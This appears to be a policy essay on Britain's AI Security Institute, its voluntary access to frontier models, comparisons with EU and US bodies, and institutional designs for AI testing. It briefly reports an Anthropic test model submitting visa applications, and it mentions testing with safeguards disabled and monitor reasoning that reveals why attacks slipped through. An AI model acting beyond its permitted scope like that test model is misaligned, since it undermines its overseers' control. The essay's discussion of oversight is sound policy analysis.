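However, anyone looking for signs of leniency towards developers can see only what AISI chose to publish. It shares some results only with developers and governments, and these could include the most awkward ones. It also has good reasons for secrecy, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. When AISI published its first results in May 2024, it did not name the five models it had tested. This protected the companies from embarrassment but made the results much less useful to anyone choosing between the models.

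The published memoranda do not set out who may change or delay a report, so it is hard to tell how much control developers have over findings about their own models. A developer could suppress a bad result with a formal veto, but it might have almost as much control without one if testers feared losing access to its next model.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has a good rule for publishing what it finds. It normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if the company isn't ready. AISI could similarly let developers correct factual errors and ask for a delay of fixed length, but not forbid publication. It would have to keep some biological and cyber details secret for longer, but it could still publish each year how many findings it had withheld and how many of those the developer had asked it to withhold.

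The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s policy advice is harder to judge than its test results. On 12 October, the day after news of the American reversal, it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out its views on how companies should develop frontier AI safely. AISI warns that progress has outpaced several risk-management practices, and that risks now arise while companies are still developing a model. But it says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort, which might later lead to formal standards.

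According to Butcher's article, Narayan planned to say in a speech that same day that the leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves. The difference may reflect AISI's caution towards companies whose models it had just regained access to. A more mundane explanation is that ministers and Parliament, not a research institute, decide on new rules.

Even so, an institute with a legal right to access models could have told ministers publicly that voluntary standards were not enough, with much less risk to its work.

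### What goodwill buys

The main defence of the voluntary system is that developers share more with a partner than with an inspector. In November OpenAI let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test its models with their cyber safeguards switched off, as AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms. Under a law that required only "access", OpenAI might have provided the public versions. These would have refused many of the tasks, so AISI would have learned much less about what the models could do.

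In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards and access to the internal reasoning of its safety monitor. Testers who can see why a safeguard missed an attack can find the next weakness faster. OpenAI also said it took no more than one business day to fix two security flaws that CAISI had found in one of its products. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

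These are real benefits, but the companies chose which successes to describe. The voluntary system also works best with developers that already want outside testing. Developers that care less about safety can opt out, and their models may most need testing.

A legal right to access need not end developers' voluntary cooperation. Bank supervisors can demand documents, and banks still talk to them informally. Parliament could set a minimum, such as two weeks with a version of the model with its safeguards off, and leave developers free to share more. Some developers would probably become more guarded once their lawyers were involved, and AISI would lose some of the cooperation it has now. How much it would lose is the main uncertainty in the case for legislation.

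### Legal powers in Europe and America

The European Union has given its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its developer is obeying the law, when documents have not settled the question, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can demand access through the developer's normal interface or other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

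A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By early December these powers had been in force for only four months, so there had been little time to find out how well they work.

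The AI Office may find it harder to use its powers than to get them, because a right to inspect models is of little use without people who know what to look for. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing for dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of control, a small fraction of AISI's annual budget. Britain has the opposite problem, with more capacity to test models but weaker legal powers to inspect them.

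The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and it does not require developers to wait for the AI Office's approval. Most of the Act would probably not apply to a model like Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use.

CAISI has no power to compel developers either. Its voluntary 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major new models before and after release. But it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls, so a developer that refuses CAISI must consider what the rest of the department might do.

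CAISI's part in the American reviews of 2026 is unclear. The September request came from the White House, and reports of it mention American agencies only in general terms. AISI's October statement lists among its partners a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be CAISI under a new name. The two institutes had worked together on Kimi K3 that July, so their technical cooperation was working well two months before the White House intervened.

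Congress may give American powers a stronger legal basis. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that senators were negotiating a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. If the bill passed, American reviews would become harder to avoid, and British tests might have to wait for those reviews more often.

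### The case for a statutory right of access

A statutory right would protect AISI if a developer withdrew after a harsh report, changed its leadership or decided that testing took too much time. It would also treat companies equally. At present, developers that cooperate accept delay and possible embarrassment that uncooperative competitors avoid.

The government's preference for regulating AI where it is used does not answer this argument. A hospital regulator can check how doctors use a model, but it cannot find out before release whether the same model can attack a power company. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* broadly supports the British approach, but finds that many existing regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise they need.

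Opponents can reply that a right of access would turn AISI into something like a regulator. AISI would need procedures for demanding a model, penalties for refusal and a way for companies to appeal. Some of its staff would spend their time on legal disputes, and engineers who joined to do research might leave. Britain is also a small market, at roughly 3% of the world economy, so a developer that found the rules burdensome could release its models there later or not at all.

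Setting the penalty is particularly difficult. A fine might not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of pounds unless Parliament tied it to worldwide turnover, as the EU did. Banning the sale of an untested model would be a stronger threat, but it would deprive British hospitals and security teams of the model while attackers abroad could still use it.

Even so, a narrow law looks worthwhile. It could apply only to the few developers of frontier models that sell in Britain, and give AISI a fixed period for testing but no power to approve or refuse a release. Two weeks should be enough for a useful first look, since AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took four days. Ministers have shown little interest in such a law. The changes Narayan planned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related breaches, but would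 not give AISI access to models. A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but such bills seldom become law without government support.

### What a British law could not do

A British statute would probably not have prevented the events of 2026, although they are the obvious argument for one. In June an American company faced a direct order from its own government. If British law had required it to share the same model, it would have had to break one country's rules, and it would almost certainly have broken Britain's. The September request was not a formal order, so a British legal duty might have given the companies a reason to refuse it. But refusing would still have risked annoying a government that had switched off Anthropic's best models three months earlier.

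Britain has already tried to use a legal power of this kind on an American company. In early 2025 it emerged that the Home Office had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers instead of complying. American officials objected, and in August the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Reports later that year described a new order that covered only British users. Testing a model is much less intrusive than reading private files, so Washington might object less. But the case shows that a company can withdraw a service from Britain, and that its home government may take its side.

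It would also be hard for a law to cover models that developers keep for their own use. These may be more capable than any model on sale, and the dangers that AISI now sees during development would appear in them first. Parliament could extend the duty to companies with staff or computers in Britain, which would cover Google DeepMind's London laboratory, but a company could then keep its most sensitive work outside Britain.

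An agreement with Washington would deal with the 2026 problem more directly. The Americans asked only to test models first. The two governments could agree that AISI and the American agencies will test at the same time, or that AISI's turn will come within, say, ten days. Neither government could enforce it in court, but a fixed limit would make a delay visible and give ministers something specific to complain about. Narayan's lobbying apparently restored access within 17 days, faster than Parliament could have passed a law.

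Britain would bargain from a better position if American agencies and companies valued AISI's work more. One useful asset is Inspect, AISI's free testing software, which evaluators in the United States and elsewhere already use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access by helping private British testing firms grow and researching neglected problems, such as how to trace what AI agents do. AISI can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. That work would continue through another interruption, but ministers would learn from it about models several months behind the strongest ones.

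## Closing a taskforce or making it permanent

The VTF lasted two and a half years. AISI, counting its months as a taskforce, has already lasted a year longer and has no closing date. A unit that will soon close can skip some work without facing the consequences, but one that carries on must eventually do that work or deal with the problems caused by neglecting it.

### Why a closing date saves time

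*A Theory of the Temporary Organization* (1995), by the management scholars Rolf Lundin and Anders Söderholm, gives a general account of such units. They describe a temporary organisation as having limited time, one task, a team formed to do it, and a change it is supposed to bring about, which they call a transition. A permanent organisation has lasting goals and a standing workforce, and its managers also have to think about its survival.

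Lundin and Söderholm divide a temporary organisation's life into four stages. First, someone persuades others that a task cannot wait. The organisers then separate the task from those people's other work so they can commit to it. Next, they shield the team from interruptions while it works. Finally, the team breaks up as planned and passes its results to permanent organisations. The VTF went through all four stages, while AISI went through the first three in 2023 and skipped the fourth.

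The theory is descriptive, and Lundin and Söderholm did not measure whether temporary units are faster. But it helps explain why other departments tolerate them. The Ministry of Defence could spare Nick Elliott, and the Treasury could accept quicker approvals, partly because neither arrangement would last. A permanent unit that wanted the same treatment would be asking other departments to keep lending it staff and the Treasury to keep prioritising its approvals indefinitely.

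A temporary unit also saves time by putting work off. Its staff will leave soon, so managers don't need to plan careers or train successors. The people who made the decisions are still in the office, so writing down the reasons seems less urgent. Auditors and MPs tend to accept short explanations during an emergency and ask for longer ones afterwards.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how long a team could skip training, record-keeping and planning for departures before its total output fell behind. Suppose these tasks take a fifth of staff time. A team that does them produces 0.8 units of work a year. A team that skips them produces 1 unit in its first year, but its output then falls by 0.15 units each year as people leave and nobody remembers how things work. After three years the second team is still ahead, with a total of 2.55 units to 2.4. The first team overtakes it during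 the fourth year and finishes that year with 3.2 units to 3.1. The true rates are unknown, but the VTF closed well before its fourth year, and AISI is now in the middle of its own fourth year.

Carroll and colleagues prefer the name "task and finish force", which is useful because whoever sets one up has to say what "finished" would mean. A minister who cannot say this probably needs a different kind of body.

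### What became of the Vaccine Taskforce

The leaders left first. Bingham went in December 2020, as she had agreed, and her deputy, Clive Dix, was interim chair until April 2021. Sir Richard Sykes took over in June. Madelaine McTernan, who had led the VTF's negotiations, succeeded Elliott as director general. The turnover did little visible harm, because the main contracts already existed and two of the successors had worked on them.

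When the VTF closed in October 2022, the UK Health Security Agency took over vaccine supply. Manufacturing went to the Office for Life Sciences, a joint unit of the health and business departments. This division made sense, since buying boosters had become an annual routine. But the permanent parts of government were changing too. The Health Security Agency had been fully operating for only a year, after ministers abolished Public Health England. Four months after the handover, the government abolished the business department that had housed the VTF.

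Contracts are fairly easy to hand over because they are written down, but a specialist's knowledge of which companies exaggerate is harder to pass on. Most of the VTF's outside specialists went back to their careers. In November 2022 Bingham told MPs that the government had let much of the VTF's preparatory work lapse, and that she had begun to suspect this was deliberate. She was defending her own legacy, but Hallett's findings also suggest that the work lapsed. Hallett recommended a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts, which would probably have been unnecessary if the VTF had left one behind.

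The planned factory capacity partly survived in another form. In April 2022 Catalent, an American contract manufacturer, took over the government's national vaccine manufacturing centre and promised to invest £120 million there, but it later put the work on hold. That December the government signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which has since built a plant in Oxfordshire that could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. However, the plant belongs to one company and makes only mRNA vaccines, so it will not help much if the next virus needs a protein vaccine.

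So closing the VTF worked well for the job that was nearly finished but badly for the unfinished one. Closing an AI evaluator in the same way would do more harm, because the VTF left behind signed contracts and a vaccinated population, whereas most of AISI's value is in people who know how to test the next model.

### AISI's changes of name, director and department

The government avoided that loss by renaming the AI taskforce and keeping its staff instead of closing it. It has kept changing the organisation around them since then.

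| Date | What changed | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and lost its summit deadline | Chair, director and researchers |
| February 2025 | The institute became the AI Security Institute and stopped working on bias and freedom of speech | Cyber, chemical and biological testing |
| Autumn 2025 | Adam Beaumont replaced Ollie Ilott as director | The research programme |
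| July 2026 | The government abolished the institute's parent department and moved it to the Cabinet Office | Name, staff and testing role |
| Summer and autumn 2026 | Henry de Zoete became director, and Jade Leung gave up her full-time post | Leung's advice, as vice-chair |

AISI's remit changed along with its name in February 2025. The 2023 policy paper had listed biased outputs among the things AISI would test for. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, removed bias from the institute's work and added a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office. No law defined the remit, so he could change it by announcement.

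Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. He wanted AISI to "become a lasting authority on AI security". He led AISI for less than a year, and De Zoete is its third head in under three years. Ilott, at least, remained in government, so his knowledge was still available.

On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just become Prime Minister, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and AISI. Science went to the business department and digital policy to the culture department.

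In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, calls the break-up of DSIT a mistake. She argues that the department, just over three years old, had only recently recovered from the disruption of being set up. She says such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. She also doubts that moving AI to the centre of government will make it easier to change public services, because the government's digital service struggled to change them when it was in the Cabinet Office.

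Her criticism fits the government's AI policy as a whole better than it fits AISI. The institute gained a shorter route to the Prime Minister and a minister, Kanishka Narayan, who now attends Cabinet. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October. If spread over four years, that would raise its £66 million annual budget by almost half.

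The move also had drawbacks. Kyle's department, which signed the non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, no longer exists, so the memoranda now depend entirely on the goodwill of the companies and the new ministers. Commons select committees are usually organised by department, so the abolition also makes it less clear which MPs should question AISI.

AISI's worst security failure began on 25 July, three days after the announcement. Nothing suggests that the reorganisation caused it. But the institute had to investigate the incident, tighten its controls, settle in a new director and change departments in the same few months, which probably slowed some of this work.

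AISI also lost its most direct personal link to the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said Leung would give up her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce. The government had no successor ready for the adviser's job. A permanent unit should plan for such gaps, even though a temporary one can ignore them, because a link that depends on one person holding two posts ends when that person leaves.

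AISI kept testing throughout, apart from the two-month pause in its riskiest cyber work. Its leaders, remit and department have proved easier to replace than the people who build its tests would be. But the first large batch of two-year appointments has not yet expired, so the harder test of whether AISI can last will come in 2027.

### CAISI under two administrations

The American institute went through a more hostile change of government. The Commerce Department set it up under President Biden after the Bletchley summit. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, and the institute's first director left the following month. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. He told it to concentrate on national security risks, foreign AI systems and voluntary work with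 companies.

Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived, as did its partnership with AISI. That autumn, as Transformer notes, the two governments promised to develop the partnership further, including by exchanging staff.

CAISI has probably changed its name again, to the "Super Intelligence" title in AISI's October statement, which would be its third name in three years. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that Trump has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", and the timing is consistent with the name change.

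CAISI's work seems to be growing, whatever the office is called. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies can let security agencies examine their most capable cyber models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies can decline and that the government cannot block a launch. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that by October the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi does not say which office runs the reviews, but CAISI is the most likely one.

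Both institutes kept their cyber and biological testing but lost the parts of their remit that a new minister disliked. An evaluator without a founding law will tend to focus more on the dangers its current ministers already worry about, which is a weakness because its job includes warning them about other dangers.

### The British AI Taskforce

Two days after it abolished AISI's department, the British government announced an AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* names the VTF as a model, because it showed what "an empowered unit, with clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do. The new taskforce is to direct the government's AI strategy, spread the use of AI through the public sector and help the economy grow.

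The press release describes the model inaccurately. It says Vallance is "best known for his leadership of the Vaccines Taskforce" (VTF) and credits him with delivering the vaccination programme. Vallance proposed the VTF, but Bingham chaired it and the NHS gave the injections.

It also departs from the lessons Vallance drew in 2021, when he praised the VTF for having one person in charge and a clear, measurable objective. Under the new arrangement, Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports to the Prime Minister, while Narayan "will lead" it. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, and sits with Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State. Ilott, AISI's founding director, runs it day to day. With so many people involved, a company with a problem would struggle to know whom to contact.

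The announcement gave the taskforce no budget, deadline or closing date, and its goal, to "transform public services", has no endpoint. By the definition that Carroll and colleagues use, it is a policy unit despite its name.

Callum Coleman, who works in public affairs at Oxford University, and Ed Lawrence, a former Treasury adviser, propose a narrower job for the taskforce in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*. They argue that it should secure guaranteed long-term access to advanced AI by the end of this parliament. They want it to offer American companies sites and electricity for data centres in return for access, and to publish a target for computing capacity within six months. To do this, the taskforce would need a ring-fenced budget, fast ministerial approval, and power to direct departments that hold up data centres.

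The plan is an improvement because it sets a date and a result that people could check. But signing an access agreement would not be enough, because someone would have to hold the companies and the US government to it for years afterwards. The plan's power to direct other departments would also go beyond what the VTF had. A taskforce with permanent power over the energy and housing ministries would soon need its own lawyers, appeals process and oversight, and would lose much of its speed.

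It is hard to tell what the taskforce has achieved so far. The two clearest gains for British AI policy since July were the October funding package, which the Treasury announced, and renewed access to American models, which the *Telegraph* credited to Narayan's lobbying.

The main risk for AISI in the new structure is that the same part of government now promotes AI and tests whether it is dangerous. Leung and Ilott connect the two, which could help because Ilott knows what an AISI warning means. But a harsh report about a model could now embarrass colleagues who are trying to get the NHS to use it.

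American officials had a similar problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both encourage the industry and regulate its safety, and critics complained that the first job weakened the second. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the American taskforce on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. They report to Trump and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. The other members include the vice president, the Treasury secretary and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Within 120 days, the group must give the president a report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the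 federal government's responsibilities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The group adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counting from that date, its report is due around 12 February 2027. The group immediately asked the president's science advisers for a study of three subjects: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

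This looks more like a task and finish force than the British taskforce does, because it has a deadline and something to deliver. But its leaders all have other full-time jobs, and it has announced no outside specialists or budget of its own, so it is closer to a committee of very senior people than to the VTF.

Most of the taskforce's powers are ones its members already had. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The taskforce discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Kupor defends this approach, arguing that fixed rules would quickly go out of date. He told Curi that one possible outcome is dividing AI regulation among existing agencies.

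The members do have influence, because Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and Michael's department buys their products. In October the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The clearest result so far concerns an accord that six companies had signed with Trump in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. It had no dates. On 3 December the taskforce met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and agreed some:

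- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Getting six rivals to accept dates within two months is a decent achievement, and a slower body might not have managed it. But the promises are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract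 on December 31.

The taskforce is also creating work that will outlast it. Michael is building a system through which companies report breaches, jailbreaks and similar problems. Someone will have to read those reports every month from March 2027 onward. The board reviews are due less than two weeks before the 120 days end, leaving the taskforce almost no time to check them. This work could end up like the VTF's volunteer registry unless the February report names a permanent owner for it.

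### One dangerous model under three designs

Britain could organise AI evaluation as a permanent taskforce, an independent body under its own Act of Parliament, or a standing evaluator that forms short-term taskforces when it needs them. To see how these options differ, suppose a government tester finds on a Monday that a model can take over a simulated hospital network even with its public safeguards on, and the developer plans to release it the following Monday.

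| | Permanent taskforce | Statutory independent body | Standing evaluator with short taskforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The developer, under pressure from the Prime Minister | The body, which can order a short delay | The developer, after a request from a minister |
| **Who pays** | The taskforce's ring-fenced budget | A levy on developers | The evaluator's budget and a small reserve |
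| **Who reviews** | The Prime Minister's office, then auditors much later | A tribunal within days, then Parliament | Someone outside the team, within a month |
| **What remains** | Personal contacts and whatever notes people kept | A published decision that binds later cases | A new regular test, a full record and staff back in their usual jobs |

The permanent taskforce would be quickest on the first day, because its chair could reach the Prime Minister by lunchtime and the Prime Minister could call the head of the company that afternoon. Most developers would probably agree to wait a week. But the Prime Minister might also want the same company to build a data centre in Britain, and could settle for a vague promise. A month later, the Prime Minister might demand more of a rival, and nobody outside those conversations could compare the two cases.

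The arrangement would also weaken with use. A Prime Minister who has to make this call every month, rather than once a year, will stop taking it seriously and delegate it to someone the developers find easier to refuse. A taskforce that never closes gradually becomes an ordinary department with unusual privileges, which other departments will want back.

A statutory body would treat the two companies alike. It could publish its threshold beforehand, order a delay of, say, 14 days if a model crossed it, and hear the developer's objections during the delay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already has somewhat similar powers, since it can impose some restrictions immediately and consider the firm's case afterwards. A levy would be affordable, and developers could not withhold it after an unwelcome finding. Six developers splitting AISI's current £66 million equally would pay £11 million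 each.

Giving the body legal powers would take time and make it less flexible. Ministers proposed an online safety regulator in 2019, Parliament passed the Act in 2023, and the regulator began enforcing the main duties only in 2025. AI models changed greatly over that period. Kupor's worry about rules going out of date applies here, although Parliament could let the body revise its own thresholds. Mistakes would also do more harm. If the Monday finding turned out to be a fault in the test, an advisory body would have wasted a few days, but a body with powers would have held up a harmless product and might face a claim for damages.

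The standing evaluator would already have people who know the test, suppliers under contract and records of how earlier models did. On Monday its director would pick eight people, including two from the National Cyber Security Centre, and ask them in writing whether the result holds and whether the developer can block it by Friday. By Wednesday a second group would have repeated the test with its own instructions and software. On Thursday the team would try to defeat the developer's fix. On Friday it would report to the developer and the minister, and the minister would decide whether to ask for a delay and whether to do so publicly. The team would disband the following week unless the director gave written reasons to keep it.

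A team like this has the closing date that makes a taskforce quick, while the evaluator handles the record-keeping and career development that a taskforce postpones. Ten such emergencies a year, each taking eight people for two weeks, would use 160 weeks of staff time, or about 3.5% of what 100 technical staff work in a year. The true burden would be heavier because the director would be tempted to pick the same eight people every time, so the evaluator would need a duty rota.

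The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has worked this way for decades. It keeps specialists on call in a "go team" that can leave for a crash site within hours. The team gathers evidence for a week or two and goes home, and permanent staff spend a year or more on the final report. The board cannot ground an aircraft, which is the FAA's decision, but it has its own statute. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department freely.

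The weak point of a standing evaluator is that developers can ignore its findings. In the hospital case, a company racing a competitor could read the team's report and still release the model on Monday. A narrow legal right of access would not prevent this. Ministers would need a separate power to order a short delay. It would be better for them to hold that power than the evaluator, because a minister can answer to Parliament for the economic cost, and testers can be franker about how uncertain their results are if they do not have to defend a ban.

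Of the three, the standing evaluator with short taskforces suits AI testing best, and AISI is fairly close to it, as its quick assessment of Kimi K3 showed. But AISI lacks protection from the next reorganisation. The political scientist David Lewis found in 2002 that 62% of the agencies the American government had created since 1946 were gone by 1997. He later found that agencies lasted longer when Congress had insulated them from presidential control.

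A short Act could give AISI some of that protection without making it a regulator. It could set out the institute's purpose, give its director a fixed term of perhaps five years, and require the institute to publish an annual report on its work. It could also separate AISI from the AI Taskforce, so that the people who promote AI have no say over what the testers report.

Narayan has already made much of the argument for this. In October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, Narayan (2026) said, so the country needed institutions "with deep expertise to act". But an Act of Parliament created the inspectors' posts and let them enter a mill without the owner's permission. AISI has many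 more than four experts, but no Act established it or gives it a right of entry.
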